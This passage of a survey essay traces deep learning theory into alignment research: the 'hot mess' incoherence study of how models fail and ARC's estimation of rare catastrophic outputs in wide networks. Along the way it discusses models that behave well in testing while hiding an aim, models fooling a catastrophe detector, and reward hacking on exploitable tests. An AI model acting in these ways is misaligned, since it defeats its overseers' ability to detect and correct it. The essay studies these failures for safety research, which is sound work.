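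The two sides also disagreed about whether the theory had helped in practice. Simon said in the podcast that companies had used µP widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it was now part of how people think about scaling. The reviewer had talked to deep learning engineers and reported that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models. Neither gave a specific company or model as an example. Published experiments, such as those from Cerebras, are better evidence, and they show real but often small gains.

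In the comments, one reader defended the theory by arguing that it had become good enough for its failure to explain large language models to be informative, and that the missing part must lie in the data. The reviewer answered that researchers had known since 2016 that networks can memorize random labels, so any explanation of generalization already had to refer to the task. The reviewer added that simple models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, had achieved more with less mathematics. This work led to sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's mixed activity into individual features. The reviewer said at least one leading company uses them in production.

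The reviewer also thought the paper was especially weak in replying to sceptics who say AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues answered that theory is already useful and that AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory on its own. They expected human experts to remain involved in any breakthrough. They also argued that people need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI. That argument doesn't depend on who discovers the theory.

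Three days later, the reviewer partly withdrew the criticism, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought of µP as the work of one brilliant person, but learned from rereading the literature that Yang built on the signal-propagation papers by Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues at Google Brain. The reviewer already knew the work by Mei and others on two-layer networks, and had missed the Google Brain papers partly because both are called "mean field theory".

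This changed the reviewer's opinion of the field because it showed a research tradition that had built up results over several years and made predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer now tells mathematically inclined newcomers to study mean field theory and Tensor Programs first. The retraction was only partial, because the reviewer still saw no established theory of why training produces models that generalize or of which features a model learns. These questions bear most directly on alignment.

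A reader who had looked up µP after the post then asked what it had to do with safety. The reader thought the method only keeps the activity inside a network at a stable size, and that it seemed unlikely to lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety. Someone, apparently the reviewer, agreed that µP is the main application of deep learning theory and that the main application to safety is "probably not that". They added that µP might discourage people from using the neural tangent kernel as their model of a real network, but that people probably weren't doing so anyway. The reviewer had mentioned µP to show that theory can succeed at something. The reader accepted that the case for Tensor Programs and the other theories in the post might be stronger.

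## Measuring incoherence in AI failures, 2023 to 2026

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote some of the signal-propagation papers behind µP, was writing about alignment before he left Google for Anthropic. He is the one who most clearly took up the subject himself among the people who led Google Brain's theory work. His 2023 essay "The hot mess theory of AI misalignment" led to a 2026 paper that measures how AI models fail.

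### The hot mess essay

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a very intelligent machine will also be very coherent, meaning that nearly everything it does serves one fixed goal. A familiar argument about superintelligent AI relies on this assumption. In that argument, people build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, its goal differs slightly from what they want, and it pursues the goal so effectively that it takes over the world in the process.

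Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, rather than more. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their aims and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to have a rival goal. They do something ill-conceived that depends on the wording of the prompt or on the random seed.

To test it, he surveyed 14 people he knew who had a doctorate or were working towards one. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. One person both helped make the list and ranked it. He didn't tell any of them the hypothesis. He asked the coherence group, among other things, how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing "a single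 fixed utility function".

One group of people ranked living creatures, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. In each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. AI models were judged much less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and its weakest part is the coherence ranking. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. He also pointed out that people might call an animal incoherent because they don't understand what it is doing. For example, a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone even if the two were equally coherent.

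Even if the rule is right, it may not be reassuring. In the essay, Sohl-Dickstein estimates an agent's effectiveness as its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. An agent with ability 10 and a share of 90% scores 9. One with ability 100 and a share of 50% scores 50, so it is over five times as effective despite being less coherent. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, liked the survey but thought it more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had left this open as something to measure, so his conclusion that people should worry less about existential risk from misaligned goals looks premature.

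The essay also records some contact between theorists and safety researchers. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's alignment team, and Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, commented on drafts. The survey's participants included Ethan Dyer, who had used Feynman diagrams to count powers of $1/n$, and a James Simon, very probably Jamie Simon of Imbue.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

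A footnote in the essay restated the hypothesis in statistical terms: a model's error is mostly bias if it reliably does the same wrong thing, and mostly variance if it does something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to measure models' errors in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the research in the summer of 2025 in the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which outside researchers work on safety with the company's staff. Sohl-Dickstein was the senior author, and Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was also among the five authors.

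They gave a model the same question many times and compared its answers. Write the correct answer as a list $y$, with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, write each of the model's answers as a list $f$ in the same form, and let $\bar f$ be the average over all runs. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,|y-f|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{|y-\bar f|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,|f-\bar f|^2}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

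Incoherence for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. The paper's main results use a related formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, which gave similar patterns.

Suppose two models each answer a four-option question 30 times. The right answer is A, and both models are wrong 18 times. One chooses B whenever it is wrong, and the other spreads its mistakes evenly across the three wrong options.

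| | Same wrong answer | Scattered wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Times it chose A, B, C, D | 12, 18, 0, 0 | 12, 6, 6, 6 |
| Average answer | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Error | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Incoherence | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first model scores 0.40 because switching between the right answer and B counts as variance. If it chose B all 30 times, it would score zero. In general, a model that is wrong in a fraction $p$ of its runs, always in the same way, has an error of $2p$ and a squared bias of $2p^2$, so its incoherence is $1-p$. A model that gives one particular wrong answer in one run out of a hundred therefore scores 0.99. A high score can thus mean that an error is rare but consistent, although Hägele and colleagues describe a score of 1 in their blog post as meaning that errors are random.

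### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The team tested models that were current in mid-2025 and write out their reasoning before answering: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge came from GPQA and MMLU, including 5,700 from MMLU. For coding, the team used 500 real software problems from SWE-bench and recorded which automatic tests each solution passed. The safety questions covered topics such as self-preservation and whether the models would accept changes to their training. They came from a dataset led by Perez, whose many co-authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan. Each model answered every question at least 30 times, for a total of 15,000 attempts per model on SWE-bench.

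Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length and divided them into equal groups. Incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. On GPQA, this relationship was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones got more answers right. On SWE-bench, where the team measured length in actions, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply. The safety questions showed the same trend. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run, though the team chose this example because it was among the most variable.

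Models reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning was substantially more incoherent, even though both halves had similar accuracy.

The team also set the reasoning length directly, using the settings that let customers choose how much a model reasons. Increasing it this way slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The team thought the extra reasoning might help models notice and correct mistakes.

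Averaging several answers reduced incoherence much more. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as expected statistically, and the bias stayed the same. For the scattered model in the table, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and the incoherence from 0.60 to 0.04, while the bias would remain 0.48. Agents can seldom use this method because actions such as deleting a file can't be undone and averaged with other attempts.

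### Mixed results for larger models

The results for model size are less clear. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were less incoherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size. The team calls this trend noisy.

Larger models had less bias and less variance in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate across the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. For example, if a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.50 to 0.15 and variance from 0.50 to 0.30, its total error falls by more than half, but its incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Both total error and incoherence matter when judging how dangerous the larger model is.

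The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 model families gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. Across the Qwen3 experiments, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size. The calculation assumes that the benchmarks' answer keys are correct. If a key is wrong on an easy question, a good model that consistently gives the right answer would be counted as biased, which could explain part of the fall in incoherence on easy questions.

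### A transformer trained to imitate an optimizer

To separate two things that training has to achieve, aiming at the right goal and getting there reliably, the team built an artificial task. They took a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A\,(x-b),$$

whose lowest point is $b$ and which curves 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. An ordinary optimizer moved downhill in steps of length 0.005. The team recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step, digit by digit.

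They then let each transformer follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from $b$ to the average final position, and variance was the spread of the final positions around that average. Both fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Incoherence also rose with the number of steps at every size, though in the smaller models it rose only until they lost the correct path and stalled. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

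I don't think the experiment shows quite that much. The transformers always chose their most probable digit, so the spread came from the different starting points, not from randomness in the model. If the starting points are spread evenly around $b$, and a model always stops halfway to $b$, its final positions will be spread evenly around $b$ too. The model would have almost no bias and count as almost completely incoherent, although it makes the same mistake every time.

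### The argument from dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues offered two reasons to expect incoherence, though they did not study what causes it. Both start from the fact that a language model is a dynamical system. Its current state determines its next word or action, which then changes the state. An optimizer is a special kind of dynamical system in which every step makes progress on some objective.

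The first reason is that such systems are rare. Take a system with two variables that change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a_{11}x + a_{12}y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = a_{21}x + a_{22}y.$$

The system moves straight downhill on some loss only if $a_{12}$ equals $a_{21}$. Otherwise it also circulates. If all four numbers are random, the probability that these two match exactly is zero. With 1,000 variables, 499,500 pairs have to match. The paper therefore states that optimizers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, and that nobody should expect AI to behave like one without considerable effort. This claim depends on a strict definition of an optimizer, under which the system must move straight downhill. If the loss only has to keep falling, small mismatches are allowed and the probability is no longer zero, though it can still be very small.

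The second reason is that random errors accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. This is true, but systematic errors accumulate too, and in the simplest case they do so faster. Suppose each step adds a constant error $b$ and an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{bias}^2 = b^2T^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2T, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+b^2T}.$$

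With $b = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, incoherence falls from 0.91 after 10 steps to 0.09 after 1,000. In the experiments, incoherence rose with more steps, so accumulation alone cannot explain this. Real models may correct steady errors more easily than random ones, or small early differences may grow as a run continues.

### Objections and replies

The research drew criticism within days of Anthropic's blog post in February 2026. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective, but in the paper an almost perfect model can have an incoherence score close to 1 if its few errors are mostly variance. RobertM saw no reason to be reassured by such a model.

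One of the researchers commented on RobertM's post that the term "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein later wrote that the team had prepared the blog post much more hastily than the paper, and he took the blame for it. The team revised both. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* described models as becoming more incoherent when they reason longer, and the revised abstract describes their failures as becoming more incoherent. The objection was right, and the new wording mostly answers it.

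A commenter raised the related problem that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors has to be unpredictable, so a measure of consistency could count skilled play as incoherent. This problem doesn't affect questions with one correct answer, but it would matter for an AI system competing against people.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about model size. RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions, and considered the Qwen3 trends to be noise. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's summary. But those two are the 2023 survey and the artificial optimizer, so neither is good evidence about large language models. Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious conclusion, that larger models are not consistently more coherent in their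 errors, fits the data.

RobertM responded to the argument that optimizers are rare by quoting Claude Opus 4.5, which noted that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, and companies build them anyway. Training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, because every interesting property takes work. He added that companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether producing an optimizer through training is harder than giving it the right goal, and the rarity argument gives no reason to think it is.

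The most important dispute for alignment is about deception. RobertM objected that the paper assumes away a model that behaves well during testing because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would consistently achieve an outcome its developers don't want, so its failures would count as bias. That is correct once the failures happen, but during testing the model makes no deliberate errors, and its other errors may be ordinary, scattered mistakes. If it misbehaved in the same way in one run out of a hundred, the formula would give it an incoherence score of 0.99. So RobertM's objection stands, and a high score shouldn't count as evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

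David Johnston, another commenter, gave the best argument for treating the research as weak evidence. Many people who worry about AI expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does. Such a model should fail competently and in a consistent direction. If models mostly fail in scattered ways on unfamiliar problems, that counts somewhat against this expectation. Sohl-Dickstein made the stronger claim that measured trends will predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments will. Scaling laws partly support him, since they extrapolated well from small models to GPT-3. But they predicted a quantity that followed the same smooth curve at every size, which incoherence does not.

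Another critic on LessWrong accepted the link between long reasoning and incoherence but questioned what caused it. Comparing runs on the same question keeps the difficulty constant, but short arguments may make only one answer plausible, while long arguments may make several plausible. Answers from long runs would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. This objection also holds, and the experiment with reasoning settings supports it, because incoherence mostly went down when the researchers lengthened the reasoning themselves. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of uncertainty in the model rather than the reason its answers vary.

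A third forum member argued that the score combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for information that would have shown the danger, or know everything relevant and still choose badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix the first kind of failure, prompting the agent to ask questions should fix the second, and whatever remains would be a problem with its values. The member gave no results, but the proposed experiment is useful because bias and variance only describe how errors are distributed, and a safety team also needs to know what caused them.

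The criticism reached policy circles in May. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepted that answers vary more on hard tasks but argued that governments shouldn't conclude from this that AI will fail by accident. She was most worried about drift, in which a model's answers stay consistent with each other but gradually stop matching reality. Kinne has founded a company with a method for detecting drift, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. The framework can treat drift as bias, but only if someone has the correct answer to compare it with. She is right that many real uses have no such answer, and Hägele and colleagues list this among their limitations.

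### What the paper recommends

The paper's practical advice is less comforting than its prediction of "industrial accidents". Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

There can be a gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and another between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. As a model improves, variance and the first gap should both shrink, but the second gap will not. If training rewards a coding model for passing tests, and some tests can be passed without fixing the bug, a better model may exploit those tests more reliably.

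The authors believe their tasks had no serious gap of this kind, so the experiments don't measure it. They still conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention than a model that coherently pursues a goal nobody trained it to pursue. That recommendation follows from the decomposition if variance and the first gap become small, whether or not incoherence increases with model size.

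### How much of this is physics

The paper clearly shows both shared authorship and organizational closeness. A leader of the Google Brain theory group wrote it with a safety researcher, at a company known for safety, and its subject is alignment. It uses almost no physics-style theory. The decomposition comes from statistics, and the paper uses neither infinite-width limits nor kernels. Among earlier physics-style work, it most resembles the measured scaling laws, because it fits separate curves to bias and variance as models grow.

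A way of working carried over. Sohl-Dickstein described his essay as an attempt to turn an assumption into a hypothesis and test it. He traced his concern with testability to his doctorate in computational neuroscience, where clever theories had survived for years because no experiment could rule them out. The habit is common among physicists but not specific to them, and he credits neuroscience for it.

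An idea from his early work on random networks might help explain the results. In the chaotic phase, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby signals by a factor $\chi$ above 1. If two runs of a language model separated in the same way, with $\chi = 1.1$ per step, their squared distance would grow about 14,000 times in 100 steps. That could grow faster than a steady error, whose square grows only as $T^2$. A researcher could measure how fast runs separate and check whether the rate predicts incoherence, but Hägele and colleagues did not attempt this.

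## Wide-network theory in alignment research, 2022 to 2026

Hägele and colleagues asked each model the same question at least 30 times, which is enough to see how ordinary mistakes vary but not to find a mistake that a model makes once in a million runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, hopes to estimate how often such rare mistakes happen by calculating from a network's weights instead of running the network. In May 2026 its researchers managed this for wide random networks, the kind that the Google Brain theorists had studied.

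### Catastrophes too rare to sample

In *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman explains ARC's goal using a scheme by which a developer could try to make a model safe. The developer would build a "catastrophe detector", perhaps out of other language models, to judge whether each output is catastrophic, then search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe and train the model not to fail on them. A clever enough model might fool the detector, but ARC's estimation work is about a different weakness, which is that the training needs an estimate of how often the model fails. With random inputs, it takes about a million runs to see a single one-in-a-million failure.

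Knowing how the model works could give a far better estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent things go wrong, each with probability one in a million. A developer who knows this can estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, while one who only watches for catastrophes would need around 10¹⁸ samples.

A failure that is rare in testing can become common when circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

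The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its methods mechanistic, a word its researchers admit they can't define precisely. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer explains the main rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. His example is whether numbers below 2³⁰ tend to have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Score each number +1 for even and −1 for odd, and suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. A sampler estimates the average score of all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from a rough argument that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another, so it counts each unchecked number's score as zero and estimates the average as 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

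That way of treating evidence makes more sense for a model that might behave well only during tests than for numbers, where it seems perverse because there is no risk of deliberate deception.

Neyman expects that the explanations ARC has in mind could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, and that an algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial understanding that a person can follow.

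### From independence to cumulants

In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be a general method for estimating quantities by reasoning, without proof or sampling. They started by presuming that two quantities are independent until someone points out a reason they aren't. For example, let $x$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a circuit multiply $x$ by itself. Presuming independence gives an average output of 0 × 0 = 0. The correct average is 1, because the two factors are the same number. Adding their covariance corrects the estimate.

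Cumulant propagation, which they described in an appendix, makes such corrections systematically. It tracks the mean, covariance and higher cumulants of the quantities in a calculation from one step to the next. Higher-order cumulants can capture the joint behaviour of larger groups of quantities.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that this is always possible if the estimator also gets a short explanation of the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Its researchers first solved some simpler problems, including estimating the permanent of a random matrix. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) credits the new goal with leading the researchers to the details that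 made cumulant propagation accurate.

### One ReLU layer by hand

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain, fully connected networks that appear throughout this history. The networks have $L$ hidden layers of $n$ ReLU neurons, $n$ inputs, no biases, and random weights with variance $2/n$. The inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over this input distribution for a fixed set of weights.

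The first layer is easy. A neuron there receives $h = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so $h$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance $|w|^2$. Each squared weight averages $2/n$ and there are $n$ of them, so a typical row of weights has norm $\sqrt2$. ReLU removes the negative half of the bell curve, and the average of what remains is

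$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(h)] = \frac{|w|}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi} \approx 0.56.$$

Sampling would need about 21,000 inputs to get this number to within 1%, because the neuron's output has a standard deviation of 0.83 across inputs. The formula also works for each neuron's exact weights. If a neuron's weights have a squared norm of 2.2 instead of 2, its mean activation is 0.59.

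A neuron in the second layer uses its own weights to add up $n$ of these activations, which gives its pre-activation. The pre-activation's average over inputs is the same weighted sum of the activations' averages. It is typically about 0.8 in size and is as often negative as positive. The variance around that average is about 1.36. If the pre-activation followed a bell curve exactly, the average activation after ReLU would be 0.97 for a neuron whose pre-activation averages 0.8, and 0.17 for one whose pre-activation averages −0.8.

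It doesn't follow one exactly, because the activations it adds up are never negative and are therefore lopsided. So the calculation is exact for one hidden layer and approximate after that.

### Carrying the cumulants through the network

The algorithm improves the approximation by tracking cumulants up to some order $K$. With $K = 1$ it tracks only the means. Setting $K = 2$ adds the covariances, and $K = 3$ adds the third cumulants, which measure lopsidedness.

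Multiplying by a weight matrix is exact at every order. Each index of a cumulant gets its own copy of the weights, so for covariances,

$$\kappa[h_i,h_j] = \sum_{a,b} W_{ia}W_{jb}\,\kappa[x_a,x_b],$$

and third cumulants have three copies.

The nonlinearity is harder. The algorithm replaces it with a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that is most accurate for the values a neuron usually receives. The coefficients have a simple meaning. For neuron $i$, $c_1^{(i)}$ is the average slope of the nonlinearity over the neuron's bell curve, $c_2^{(i)}$ is the average second derivative, and so on. If the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with covariance $C_{ij}$, the covariance of the outputs is

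$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(h_i),\phi(h_j)] = c_1^{(i)}c_1^{(j)}C_{ij} + \tfrac12\,c_2^{(i)}c_2^{(j)}C_{ij}^2 + \tfrac16\,c_3^{(i)}c_3^{(j)}C_{ij}^3 + \dots$$

Third and higher cumulants add further terms. Wu and colleagues list these terms using diagrams that extend the cluster expansion, a method from statistical physics.

A computer has to cut the series off somewhere, and here the obvious version of the algorithm fails. In the first layer, two different neurons in a network of width 256 typically have a covariance of about 0.125, which shrinks as the network gets wider. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, 2, at any width. With ReLU, $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 \approx 0.28$ for both neurons, and the series gives:

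| | Two different neurons | A neuron with itself |
|---|---|---|
| First term only | 0.0313 | 0.500 |
| First two terms | 0.0319 | 0.659 |
| Exact answer | 0.0319 | 0.682 |

One term is accurate to within 2% for different neurons but misses more than a quarter of the variance. Widening the network doesn't shrink that gap, so the algorithm handles repeated neurons separately. For a variance, it calculates the averages of $\phi(h)$ and $\phi(h)^2$ directly, which requires only one-dimensional integrals. At higher orders, it expands both the nonlinearity and its powers. When $K$ is odd, it also keeps one number summarizing the next order, such as the average variance when it otherwise tracks only means. Without these two corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

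### A speed-up by a factor of the width

With the corrections, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error proportional to $1/n^K$ at a fixed depth, while sampling with $N$ inputs gives an error proportional to $1/N$. Covariance propagation, the case $K = 2$, takes about as much compute as running the network on $n$ inputs, because both mainly multiply $n \times n$ matrices. For large $n$, it is roughly as accurate as sampling with $n^2$ inputs, which takes about $n$ times as much compute.

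The theorem extends this to higher accuracy. For a target error $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ and the best algorithm takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. To reach this speed, the algorithm stores the cumulants as products of smaller matrices rather than separately, since there are $256^3$, or about 17 million, third cumulants at width 256. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU, but Wu and colleagues believe the result extends to other nonlinearities.

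Their experiments did use ReLU. At width 256, they compared the estimates for five random networks with averages over 17 billion samples. The best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples evenly instead of drawing them independently, gained only a factor of 1 to 10 over ordinary sampling.

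Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as $(L/n)^K$ for a network of depth $L$, and their measurements roughly agree. If the conjecture is right, making a network eight times deeper multiplies the error with third cumulants ($K = 3$) by 512, whereas the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

### Rare events and training without samples

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold, so that each output is 1 if its pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

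If the true probability is one in a million, the chance that any of 5,695 samples exceeds the threshold is about 0.6%. Sampling therefore nearly always estimates zero, and when it doesn't, its estimate is at least 175 times too high. On average, it does worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundred times lower than the smallest that sampling can usefully estimate. It also did better than every alternative tested until the probabilities were almost a hundred times lower than that.

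It can do this because the threshold is just another nonlinearity. A normally distributed variable with mean −0.8 and variance 1.36 has about a 0.06% chance of exceeding 3, whether or not anyone has observed it doing so. This is encouraging, but the estimate depends on the tail having the shape that the low-order cumulants suggest.

A developer could also use the estimates for training, because it is possible to calculate how they change with each weight. Training on a calculated loss could make a danger less likely even if it never appears in the samples, whereas ordinary training would ignore it. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. One likely reason is that the guarantees apply only to random weights,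 and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

The algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the researchers did little to speed up their code.

### The problem of trained networks

Low-order cumulants contain most of the information in a random network, but useful AI systems are trained, and training can make a particular high-order cumulant important. For example, nine numbers could each be chosen at random from +1 and −1, and a tenth set to their product. Any nine of the ten are independent, so a method that tracks fewer than ten numbers together can't distinguish them from ten random signs. A network could learn to do something dangerous only when the product of all ten is −1, which never happens with these numbers but happens half the time with random signs.

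ARC's planned solution is to watch training, record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and pass it to the estimator as "advice". One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution, for which a method like cumulant propagation might work. Watching training may be essential, because most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals only its behaviour.

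Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The plan also requires a mathematical definition of good behaviour and ways to handle real data instead of Gaussian inputs, and ARC has recently spent little time on either. Existing mathematics helps more with random networks than with any other part of the problem.

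### The contest at depth 32

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wanted better algorithms for random networks, and in May 2026 it started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as depth grows but strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. Contestants could use any method and unlimited help from AI models. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first main round used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, four times as many as in the warm-up.

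At that depth, sampling did better. The organizers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. Team Puffi entered both kinds of method. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, it reported a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for an entry developed from ARC's algorithm. Its second entry, which it described in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* as structured numerical integration with an analytic correction, scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better.

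In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) explains where the sampling-free approach failed. Tracking all third cumulants through 32 layers would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the compute budget, so Pepper kept a summary that took less computation and trained a model to correct it. Quasi-Monte Carlo was 3.9 times more accurate than this method with the same amount of arithmetic. But when Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the calculation was 4.7 times more accurate than quasi-Monte Carlo. Cumulants are therefore still informative at depth 32, but they are hard to calculate accurately enough within the compute budget.

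Another contestant, jamesrahenry, replied to Pepper's *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026) with measurements of how the comparison depends on the network's shape. The table shows the error of covariance propagation divided by the error of plain sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, so a number below 1 means covariance propagation did better.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
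|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

Under ARC's conjecture, covariance propagation has an error of order $(L/n)^2$. Plain sampling with the same compute can draw about $2n$ samples, so its error is of order $1/n$, and the ratio of the first error to the second should grow as $L^2/n$. The ratio in the table grows roughly this way while covariance propagation is more accurate, then levels off in the deepest networks. The contest's first round used networks with almost exactly the depth and width at which the two methods are equally accurate.

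Adding third cumulants did not help much in deep networks. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that ARC's own third-order program had a 46-fold advantage at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold advantage at depth 32, where it was also unstable.

For the second round, the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's experiments with four hidden layers. In *Everything we tried* (2026), 504aldo described an entry that tracks third cumulants and an approximation to the fourth that takes little compute. The entry scored about 200 times better than pure sampling and ranked around tenth.

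The two rounds support ARC's claim about wide networks and show how much depth matters. The evidence for the matching sampling principle would have been stronger if sampling had lost at every network shape. ARC can reply that nobody has yet found the best mechanistic algorithm for deep networks, but this claim is difficult to test.

### What the algorithm owes to the physicists

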